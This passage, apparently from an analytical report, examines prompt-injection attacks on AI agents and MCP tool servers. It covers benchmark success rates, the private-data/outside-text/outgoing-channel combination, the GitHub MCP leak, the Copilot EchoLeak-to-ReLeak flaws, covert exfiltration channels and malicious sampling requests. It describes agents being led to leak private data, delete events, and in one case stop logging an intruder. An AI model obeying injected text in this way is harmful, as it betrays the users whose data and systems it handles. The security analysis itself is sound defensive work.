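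Jia and colleagues also tried 100 malicious tools on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each competed with 19 other tools, and the agent selected the malicious tool in 22 cases. With only 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 31%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 92%, because the attacks had been trained against a different model and faced more competing tools.

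The paper's results only partly support its observation that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they follow descriptions better. GPT-5.1 selected the tool less often than GPT-5-mini when the attack targeted the user's prompt, but more often when it targeted the conversation history or the list of installed tools. The newer Qwen-3.5-9B selected the tool less often than Qwen-3-8B in all three tests, although the attack had been trained against the older model, which gave it an advantage there.

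The researchers tested four existing detectors, including one built specifically for MCP, on 200 malicious and 200 harmless tools. The detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious ones. They look for suspicious commands, but the malicious tools' descriptions read like sales copy.

StruQ did better, cutting selection of the malicious tool from 43% to 8% in the user-prompt test on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to damage to the model's ability to use tools. But correct selections on harmless tasks fell only from 18% to 15%, which seems too little to explain it. The model also picked the right tool less than a fifth of the time even before this fall, so it is a poor guide to the models people connect to their accounts.

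### Resistance in 2026

AgentDojo, a test that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, established the usual way of measuring resistance to injected instructions. It pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, plants the attacker's text in a tool result, and uses a program to check whether the model's tool calls achieved either. Its scores for 2024 models are now out of date. Newer tests keep the basic design but vary the attacker, the number of attempts and the definition of success, so their percentages often measure different things.

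The broadest recent comparison of models' resistance to prompt injection appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on the model's testing and risks. Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. TechFeed reports that it draws on 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, and that it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the main results. With one attempt, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

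Anthropic helped build the test on which its model came first. The involvement of partners makes outright bias less likely, but a developer can also score higher on a test simply by knowing its contents well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports how often the model withstands an indirect injection, averaged over individual queries. The figure rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than injection in general. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's results for the earlier GPT-5.6 show that attacks through tools and outside content succeed more often than attacks typed into the chat.

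| Test | Model | Attacker's means | Attempts | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | An installed tool; no knowledge of the model or the request | 1 | Agent selects the malicious tool | 71% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | The same | 1 | Agent selects the malicious tool | 22% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | A stock of 1,130 attacks | 15 | At least one attack works | 20.0% |
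| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | A stock of 1,130 attacks | 15 | At least one attack works | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 1, averaged | Injection redirects the agent | 0.21% |

The ranking of models changes with the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The order reversed in another test in the Opus 5 card, which Anthropic ran without additional safeguards: attacks succeeded in 0.93% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. A company choosing a model for its resistance to injection would need a test that resembles its own use.

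No attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agents in 129 test scenarios, The Decoder reports. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3% (approximately three divided by the number of trials). Attackers, however, deliberately look for cases the testers left out. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's own browser agent.

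Another benchmark, LivePI, produced much higher rates in May 2026, ranging from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* leaderboard. The leaderboard lists neither the number of attempts nor what the attacker knew, so it is better evidence of how these models compare than of how dangerous any of them is.

### What repetition does to a low rate

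An attacker can send a second email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, an attacker would need about 346 independent attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

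Developers have published rates for repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked against them. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

| Model and setting | Rate at 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
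| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts, mainly because an average rate hides differences between scenarios. Suppose half of all scenarios give the attacker a 2% chance per attempt and the other half give none. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 43% overall, rather than the 63% the formula gives. The differences can be wide. Opus 4.6, for example, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment.

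Real attempts depend on one another in other ways. An attacker who sees why a message failed can write a better one, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Defenders may notice a run of strange messages and block the sender, which lowers the chance of success.

Independence matters less when an attacker sends one message to many people. If the message succeeds 0.2% of the time and 10,000 assistants read it, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the outcomes are related. Related outcomes only make the total less predictable, since the message could fail everywhere or work on every assistant with the same weakness. The figure of 20 is only illustrative because the 0.2% rate comes from a benchmark's own attacks and scenarios.

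### Evidence of criminal use

Every rate so far comes from researchers and developers attacking test systems. The evidence that criminals use injection against real victims is much thinner, and most of it comes from companies that sell defenses against it.

Attempts at indirect prompt injection are well documented. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text intended to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for these attacks. Both reports establish intent, but the presence of hidden text on a website doesn't show that any agent made a payment.

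OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including packages, MCP servers and "skills", which are sets of instructions that users add to an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that the researchers had already flagged as suspicious, not 22% of all servers. This figure does not measure how many people installed them. The study also found that 82% were malicious from the first version observed, so most of these publishers did not use the delayed switch that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

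TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports Forever Security's account of finding a malicious `AGENTS.md` file in a customer's downloads folder. Programming agents read files with that name for guidance on a project, so the attacker had put the injection where agents look for instructions. The file contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and later reproduced it with Codex and Claude Code. The company could not establish how the file had arrived, but assumed that a compromised website had delivered it.

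Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described a successful attack to Clubic. A company was using AI agents to check its security logs for signs of intrusion. Attackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, which they knew would be logged. An agent obeyed the instruction and stopped recording their activity for a while. Merveille didn't name the company, and Clubic cites no independent confirmation.

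None of these reports describes a loss on the scale of the Salesloft Drift theft, which involved no injection. Criminals may still find stolen credentials easier to use than injection. Victims may also overlook some injections, because the resulting calls look legitimate in a service's logs.

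## Combining private data, outside text and outgoing channels

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that an outsider can write, and has an outgoing channel, which is any route by which data can leave the user's control. Without private data or an outgoing channel, an injection may still change the assistant's next tool call but gain the attacker nothing. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", gave this combination of three conditions its usual name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

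### Willison's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an outsider's, so outside text in the context may direct the next tool call.
2. If the assistant can read private data, the text can direct it to do so.
3. If the assistant has an outgoing channel that reaches the attacker, the text can direct it to send the data there.
4. Nobody can guarantee that a model will refuse, so the only reliable protection is to remove one of the ingredients.

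Willison was writing for people who connect tools themselves. He observed that companies had usually fixed leaks in their own products by closing the outgoing channel. No company can do that for tools that a user has combined from different sources.

Private data is hard to remove from this combination because an assistant may hold some before the user connects any account. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how Ayush Paul got Claude in July 2026 to reveal a user's name, home city and employer from its memory of earlier conversations.

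Outside text is just as hard to keep out. Even if a user connects only a folder of documents, it probably contains files that somebody else wrote. In two of the attacks on Microsoft Copilot described below, the attacker put the text in a link, and it reached the model as if the user had typed it, so disconnecting every tool that reads email or web pages would not have kept it out.

The first step is now the most out of date. In 2025 Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick an assistant that combined private data, outside text and an outgoing channel. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 injection attempts against Claude Code in 72 scenarios. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, a setting in which software decides which actions may go ahead.

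Willison welcomed the result but wanted independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could catch an injection that gets the agent to install an ordinary-looking software package that steals the data. Repeated attempts at one scenario also add little new information, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of attempts. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with about 4% of scenarios being vulnerable. The word "easily" no longer fits the strongest models, but the fourth step requires only that a model might not refuse.

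### Harms that need no outgoing channel

An attacker needs all three parts of the trifecta to steal data by injection, but can cause damage with less. Nassi and colleagues used outside text and a tool that could make changes to get Google's assistants to delete a calendar event and open the windows of an apartment, without needing to send out any private data.

A safeguard against deletion may not prevent data theft, and vice versa. Read-only access to a calendar stops the assistant from deleting events, but it can still read them and send their contents elsewhere. Blocking outgoing channels prevents that theft, but an assistant with write access can still delete the events.

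An injection can also corrupt the assistant's answer. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. In the help page that Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that injected text could still affect the accuracy of a reply. If injected text makes a briefing say that Halden Foods expects a 30% discount, a sales manager may offer one, and the attacker benefits without seeing any data.

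An agent can delete the wrong files or clear a live database by mistake, with no attacker involved. Willison treats this as a separate safety problem from prompt injection.

### Counting the routes in the Thursday example

The sales manager's three tools make it possible to count the ways data could leave. Let P be the set of tools that can read private data, U the set that can bring in text from outsiders, and E the set that can send data out. An attack needs one tool from each set, and the same tool can fill more than one role. The number of possible routes is therefore

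|P| × |U| × |E|

where |P| is the number of tools in P, and so on.

All three of the manager's tools hold private data and can contain text from outsiders, who send calendar invitations, write customer complaints and, if one of the twelve repositories is public, file issues there. Two of the tools can also send data out. The calendar can invite an outside guest, who receives the event's description, and the repository tool can post to the public repository. A leak could combine any of the three sources of outside text with any of the three sources of private data and either outgoing channel, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 routes. In one, a complaint in the customer database leads the model to read the calendar and post what it finds as a public issue.

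| Set-up | \|P\| | \|U\| | \|E\| | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tools as connected | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Calendar read-only | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Calendar read-only, no posting to the repository | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three as connected, plus a tool that opens web pages | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

Making the calendar read-only halves the number. Turning off posting as well reduces it to zero, however much private data and outside text remain, but the manager can then no longer file issue 212. This is why Willison advises removing one ingredient completely. Adding a web tool doubles the original number even though the tool holds no private data, because it can both bring in outside text and send data out.

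The number of routes is useful for comparing set-ups, but it does not measure the probability of theft. Eighteen routes do not make theft eighteen times as likely as one, because they all depend on the same model following an injection. Theft needs only one route, and all eighteen are blocked if the model ignores the injection. A model is also more likely to follow some routes than others. The count includes only the outgoing channels that somebody has noticed.

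### The GitHub case

A single tool server can provide private data, outside text and an outgoing channel. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with GitHub's official server. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop. They then filed an issue containing a prompt injection in the public repository, where anyone can file issues.

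The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The model read the planted issue and then the private repositories. It wrote what it found into a public pull request (a proposed change to a repository's files) on the Pacman game. The pull request named private projects and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

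The attack exploited no bug in the tool server, which runs with the user's own account access, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. That is true of the injection, but narrower access would have prevented this leak, because a token limited to the public repository would have left the model nothing private to read. Invariant Labs accepts that such limits help but considers them rigid, and recommends its own product, which can restrict an assistant to one repository per session.

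By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs believes many users choose "always allow" instead, though it gives no figures.

Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, wrote that he had worried about users combining separate servers for private data, outside text and outgoing channels, but found that GitHub's server provided all three. The Supabase server in the General Analysis demonstration did too, since it could read private tables, read customers' tickets and write replies to them. A user who connects only one server may therefore already have combined all three.

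There is little public record of GitHub's response. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, a developer who writes as akhilesharora found no statement from GitHub and no entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. According to the same page, someone reported reproducing the attack in August 2025 and got no official reply. The original demonstration gives no success rate and used a model that is now old, so it is better evidence about the server's permissions than about current models.

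### Parasitic toolchains

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common it is for MCP tools to bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. They use the term "parasitic toolchain" for an attack in which outside text gets a model to link legitimate tools of all three kinds and send out private data. The attacker doesn't need to install a malicious server or know which tools the victim has.

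The researchers collected 1,360 tool servers, with 12,230 tools, from two marketplaces and a GitHub list. They used a language model to assess from each tool's description whether it could access private data, bring in outside text or send data out, and three reviewers checked its assessments. The researchers then ran the resulting 5,666 candidates in Cursor, using planted test data where they could, and confirmed 1,062.

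| Confirmed ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

These counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed credentials for outside services that the researchers could not easily obtain, and others needed complex software or did not run properly. Servers tied to an outside account are the most likely to hold private data. The sample also leaves out servers that companies run remotely. That may be why only two servers had all three abilities, even though the well-known GitHub and Supabase servers both had them in 2025.

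Multiplying the tool counts gives 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million possible routes through the collection. Nobody installs every tool, so this number doesn't measure anyone's actual risk. To find out how often a route works, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools, nine across different servers and one within a single Microsoft 365 server. They set Cursor to run every call without asking, gave it a routine request that would bring in the planted text, and tried each chain ten times.

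Nine of the ten chains sent private data out at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, worked in eight of its ten trials. The chain that never succeeded combined a web scraper, a planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to link largely unrelated tools, which is plausible but based on only ten chains.

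In a second experiment, they tested the best chain's three tools with seven model settings, five hosts and three wordings of the injection. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 53 of 75, and DeepSeek-R1, which they tested in four hosts, failed in 45 of 60. All of these models are now more than a year old.

Zhao and colleagues see MCP, rather than the models, as the root cause because it neither keeps outside text away from later tool calls nor limits what those calls may do. Their results only partly support this. The protocol helps explain how much a misled model can reach, but it was the same in every trial, so it cannot explain why some models resisted every attack and others failed in most. The host may also matter. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex but in only 3 of 60 in the other four hosts, although the researchers report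 that models behaved similarly across hosts.

### Microsoft Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email, files and chats. Researchers have published a series of attacks on it and on the consumer version, Copilot Personal. Microsoft fixed the flaws behind each attack, but the repeated attacks show how hard it is to find every outgoing channel, even when one company controls the whole product.

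*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the earliest of the four. The attacker sent an email that the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. The injection in the email led Copilot to include an image in its reply whose address contained private data. The browser requested the image automatically.

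Microsoft had several safeguards in place. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but it missed the email, which read like instructions to its human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies, but it missed links written in a less common format. A Content Security Policy, which lists the sites a page may load images from, excluded the attacker's site but allowed Microsoft's own services. One of these, a Teams service, fetched outside addresses on request, so the browser was able to reach the attacker's site through it.

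Microsoft fixed the flaws and, according to Ravia, confirmed that no customers were affected. He also published the list of allowed image sources, which included the search engine Bing.

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that used Bing to carry data out of Copilot's enterprise search. It began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search query, which Copilot also treated as instructions. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any image in the reply into harmless text, but it acted only once the reply was complete, and the browser requested the image before then. The request went to Bing's image search, which the policy allowed, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address, carrying the data out.

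Varonis reports that Microsoft patched SearchLeak and rated it critical. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no known use of the flaw outside the research.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (18 August 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that started with a click on a link. An undocumented setting in the link made Copilot follow the attacker's instructions when the page opened. If the user had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, Copilot could search those too. The outgoing channel was Copilot's ability to fetch web pages, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo*. The attack could continue after the user closed the tab because it ran on Microsoft's servers.

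CoSnitch also allowed an attack that needs no outgoing channel. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, the page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, and changing the password did not remove them. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025 and had fixed it by the day of publication, about eight months later. Varonis found no evidence that criminals had used it.

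On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs, the successor to the team that found EchoLeak, published ReLeak, which has three outgoing channels. All three begin with an email and need no click. In the first, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Copilot put private data into an image address that Bing then fetched. In the second, Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software opened it. In the third, the researchers found a way to reach the internet from Copilot's code interpreter, a closed environment for running programs.

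| Case | How the attacker's text arrived | Outgoing channel | Repaired | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Image fetched through Teams or SharePoint | Before publication | None |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Link the user clicked | Image fetched through Bing | Before publication | None |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Link the user clicked | Copilot's own web requests | By 18 August | None |
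| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Bing; software that opens documents; code interpreter | 15 November; 11 November; 17 September | None |

The researchers reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, weeks after Varonis had published SearchLeak as patched. Attackers could evidently still use Bing to extract data. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico identify Bing as the service involved, but TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) names Teams. TechRadar also suggests that Microsoft introduced the Content Security Policy after EchoLeak, but Ravia's account shows that EchoLeak bypassed a policy already in place.

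TechRadar explains that the policy was not enough because it restricts the employee's browser but not Microsoft services that fetch an address from their own servers. Closing off one such service leaves the others open, and new Copilot features can add more.

No thefts have been reported for the four published flaws, which suggests that criminals were not using them on a large scale. But thefts could have gone unnoticed, because Cato and Varonis cannot inspect every customer's records, and the outgoing requests came from trusted Microsoft services or from software that normally fetches web pages. Although Microsoft was in a better position to detect thefts, these accounts attribute a statement about victims to Microsoft only for EchoLeak.

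### Why "read-only" does not mean "cannot leak"

A read-only tool can leak the records it reads even though it cannot change them. In SearchLeak, Copilot's enterprise search found data and leaked it by displaying an answer, without needing to change a record or send a message.

A tool that opens web pages chosen by the model can also send data out. Each request includes the address of the page or image, and if the model writes that address, it can put data in it. For example, a request for a picture named "C-1187 renews 31 January" gives the server's owner a customer number and a contract date, even if no such picture exists.

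With a read-only calendar and no posting to the repository, the sales manager's setup had no routes left. But if the host automatically loads images from any address the model writes, the host itself belongs in E, and the number of routes returns to 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. The manager could not have learned this from the consent screens for the three services.

Companies often respond by listing the destinations an assistant may contact. Willison describes two cases in which outsiders could still receive data through a listed destination. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive the data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, was allowed to contact Anthropic's own file service. Researchers at PromptArmor got it to upload a user's files there under an attacker's credentials, so the attacker could then download them.

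Data could also leave through two channels that looked even more harmless. Notion's agent could send data out in the text of a web search. Without approval, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email only to the user's own inbox, but those emails could contain images hosted on an attacker's server, and opening an email sent a request to that server.

Paul's attack on Claude used the narrowest channel, the order in which Claude opened links. Claude's web tool could not open an address the model had composed, so the model could not send data by writing it into an address. But the tool could open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the answer by opening the links in order. Each choice among 26 equally likely links conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information. That is fast enough to steal a name, though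 slow for a database. Anthropic closed the channel by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched.

### Pynt's 92% estimate

The best-known estimate of the danger of combining MCP servers comes from Pynt (2025), which sells API security software. Pynt put the risk at 9% with one server and 92% with ten. Yosef explains in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* that the company scored each server on whether it processed untrusted input and whether it offered a sensitive capability, such as running code or accessing files. According to Pynt, 13% of servers processed untrusted input, 72% offered a sensitive capability, and the 9% that did both counted as high-risk.

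If a user picks *n* servers at random, the chance that at least one is high-risk is 1 − 0.91ⁿ. For ten servers this is about 61%. Pynt's model adds the possibility that one server brings in the text and another performs the dangerous action. The chance that a random set contains both abilities somewhere is

1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

Here 0.87ⁿ is the chance that no server accepts outside input, and 0.28ⁿ is the chance that none has a sensitive capability. The last term adds back the sets with neither, which the formula would otherwise subtract twice.

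| Servers | At least one high-risk server | Both abilities somewhere in the set | Pynt's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% |

Counting combinations raises the ten-server figure from 61% to 75%, still 17 percentage points below Pynt's. No random draw from Pynt's own data can close the gap, because a quarter of ten-server sets would contain no server that accepts outside input, so Pynt must have assumed something more. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, which also gives the five-server figure, notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula. From three servers upwards, Pynt's figures closely follow 1 − 0.78ⁿ, as if each server carried a risk of 22% instead of 9%, but this fit does not explain how Pynt reached them.

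Yosef's study estimates how often a set of servers has the abilities an attack would need. His report page calls these sets "high-risk", which fits what he measured, but Pynt's press release changed this to "exploitation risk", and VentureBeat reported a 92% probability of exploitation. A probability of exploitation would also depend on how often attackers try, which model the user runs and the period covered.

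The server counts from Zhao and colleagues give a very different result from Pynt's. A user who picked ten servers at random from their collection would have about a 21% chance of getting all three of Willison's ingredients. The two figures measure different things, since Pynt counts servers that can do damage as well as those that can leak data, and Zhao and colleagues counted only abilities they had seen work. Neither figure describes a real user well, because people choose tools that are useful together, and the sales manager needed only three tools to combine all the ingredients.

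## Calls to other models and agents

The count of 18 routes in the Thursday example is based on the assumption that data sent to a tool server stays there until a tool sends it out. But a tool can call another company's model privately. A tool server can also request text from the host's model, and an agent can assign part of a job to another agent. The manager's data may then reach companies that weren't named on any consent screen.

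### A model call inside a tool

Suppose the company behind the sales manager's customer database adds automatic summaries. Its record on Halden Foods contains four years of call notes, so the tool server sends them to an outside model and returns only a summary:

```
Host             → database server   find_customer("Halden Foods")
Database server  → outside model     call notes, instruction to summarize
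Outside model    → database server   summary
Database server  → host              tool result with the summary
```

Only the first and last of these messages involve the host, so from its side the exchange looks like an ordinary lookup. MCP doesn't require a server to report that a model wrote part of a result.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | The briefing and, in some hosts, the tool call and its result | That an outside model read the notes |
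| Host | The call and the summary | The notes, the instruction, the outside model |
| Provider of the assistant's model | The context, including the summary | The notes, the instruction, the outside model |
| Database company | The notes, the instruction, the summary | The rest of the conversation |
| Outside model's provider | The notes, the instruction, the summary | The rest of the conversation |

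The provider of the assistant's model therefore sees a short summary, while a company the manager may never have heard of sees four years of notes. This may still be reasonable. The database company may have a contract that forbids the outside provider from keeping the notes, and a shorter tool result leaves less private data in the assistant's context for an attacker to steal through an injection. But the manager cannot check any of this, and the host's privacy settings do not affect what the outside provider keeps. Data-protection law adds duties for each further company that handles the notes.

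The summary is also less reliable than the record. If the outside model misreads the renewal date, the host receives the wrong date as a database result. A prompt injection in a customer's complaint can steer the outside model too, which has no tools in this example but writes text that the assistant will read.

### Sampling

MCP's "sampling" feature lets a tool server use the host's model instead. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) sets out the current sequence, which for the customer notes would be:

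```
Host             → database server   find_customer("Halden Foods")
Database server  → host              input required: notes, instruction
Host             → manager           prompt for review (recommended)
Host             → host's model      notes, instruction
Host's model     → host              summary
Host             → manager           summary for review (recommended)
Host             → database server   same call again, summary attached
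Database server  → host              tool result
```

Here the host has much more control. It chooses the model and can treat a model name from the server as a hint. It can change or ignore the server's general instructions to the model without telling the server, and it can refuse the request. The notes go only to a provider the host already uses. The server needs no API key because the host or its user pays for the text the model generates.

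Most of the protections are only recommendations. Hosts "should" let a person review requests and "should" limit how often servers make them. Hosts must respect the length limit on the model's output, but the server sets that limit.

A server can also ask the host to add context from every connected server to the prompt. With this setting, the database company could request text based partly on the manager's calendar. The host may refuse, and the maintainers have deprecated the setting.

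The server can include tools in its request if the host supports this. The host's model writes the tool calls, and the server runs them and sends back the results for another round. A single call by the assistant can therefore trigger a long series of model calls directed by the server.

### Unit 42's attacks through sampling

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious tool server for summarizing code and connected it to a widely used programming assistant. In three demonstrations, the server added hidden instructions to the prompts it sent to the assistant's model.

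In one case, the called model wrote a fictional story as well as the summary, which added about 1,000 words at the user's expense. The assistant condensed tool results before displaying them, so the user saw only the summary. In another case, the model's output included an instruction that entered the conversation, and the assistant answered the user's next question in the style of a pirate. In the last case, the model used a file-writing tool to save its response on the user's computer. The response mentioned the file only in the text of the summary.

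Unit 42 tested one host and gave no success rates. It acknowledges that a host showing full responses might have revealed the story. The attacks also work only if the user has connected the malicious server.

Only the theft of model time depends on sampling. A malicious server could put the pirate instruction in an ordinary tool result and could try to trigger the file-writing tool the same way. Unit 42 did not name the assistant, and its article includes no reply from the vendor.

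### Multi-round-trip requests

Before July 2026, a remote server that needed something from the host during a tool call usually requested it over a connection that stayed open. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026) explain in *Multi Round-Trip Requests* that this was hard to operate because a large service runs on many machines, so one machine could send the request and another receive the response. Users could also take days to respond, or never respond.

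The server now returns its questions in a result marked as incomplete, which ends the request. The host then repeats the call with the answers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, one result can request both a confirmation from the user and text from the host's model. If the user declines, the host doesn't have to send anything, because the server isn't waiting.

The server may also attach a `requestState`, a string that records unfinished work. The host must return this string unchanged. Roth and colleagues say the server must treat the host as an untrusted intermediary and validate the string. If the string contains data about a particular user, the server must also tie it cryptographically to that user.

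An example on the Model Context Protocol Blog shows why validation matters. A server requests confirmation before deleting three files and attaches a `requestState` string. The string looks random, but it is text in a common encoding and decodes to a step number and three file names. If a server trusted such a string without checking it, a compromised host could substitute other file names.

The revision also restricts servers to making these requests in response to a tool call, a request for a document or prompt template, or a request for the result of a long-running task. Listing a server's tools can no longer lead to a model call at the user's expense. The US National Security Agency had complained in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published two months before the revision, that MCP reversed the usual pattern of clients querying servers. The new limits partly address that complaint.

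Human review is still optional. In the official Ruby library, once a programmer registers a function to handle sampling, the software fulfils the server's requests and repeats the call automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. The user sees the prompt only if the host's programmer has set the host to display it.

### The replacement for sampling

The same revision deprecated sampling. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argued that few hosts supported sampling, that it was complicated to implement correctly, and that servers could call a model provider directly. The proposal describes the effect on security as "net positive", because attackers could use sampling for prompt injection and data theft, and states that deprecation introduces no new security concerns.

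Sampling still works. The old form of request fails on connections that use the July version, but a server can put the same request in an incomplete result. According to the Model Context Protocol registry of deprecated features, sampling could be removed as early as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

The recommended replacement is a private call like the one in the customer-notes example. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, a guide for programmers, advises them to call a provider from the tool server with their own API key. According to the guide, this requires changing only one line of the tool's main function.

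| Risk | With sampling | With a direct call |
|---|---|---|
| The server uses up the user's model allowance | Yes | No, the server's operator pays |
| The server obtains context from other connected servers through its model request | Possible if the host agrees | No |
| An injection in the notes distorts the summary | Yes | Yes |
| The summary brings an injection into the assistant's context | Yes | Yes |
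| The notes go to a provider the host did not choose | No | Yes, unless both use the same one |
| The host can inspect or refuse the prompt | Yes | No |
| A thief can steal a model API key from the server | No, the server needs none | Yes |

Van Gent is right that removing sampling removes some risks. The claim that it raises no new concerns is harder to defend, because the recommended replacement hides the prompt from the host and puts another credential on the server. The practical loss is probably small, since few hosts supported sampling and servers could always call a model provider without going through the host.

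The July revision standardizes the labels that let monitoring software follow a tool call from the host through the server to any services the server calls. This works only if the server's operator records those calls and shares the records.

### Agent2Agent

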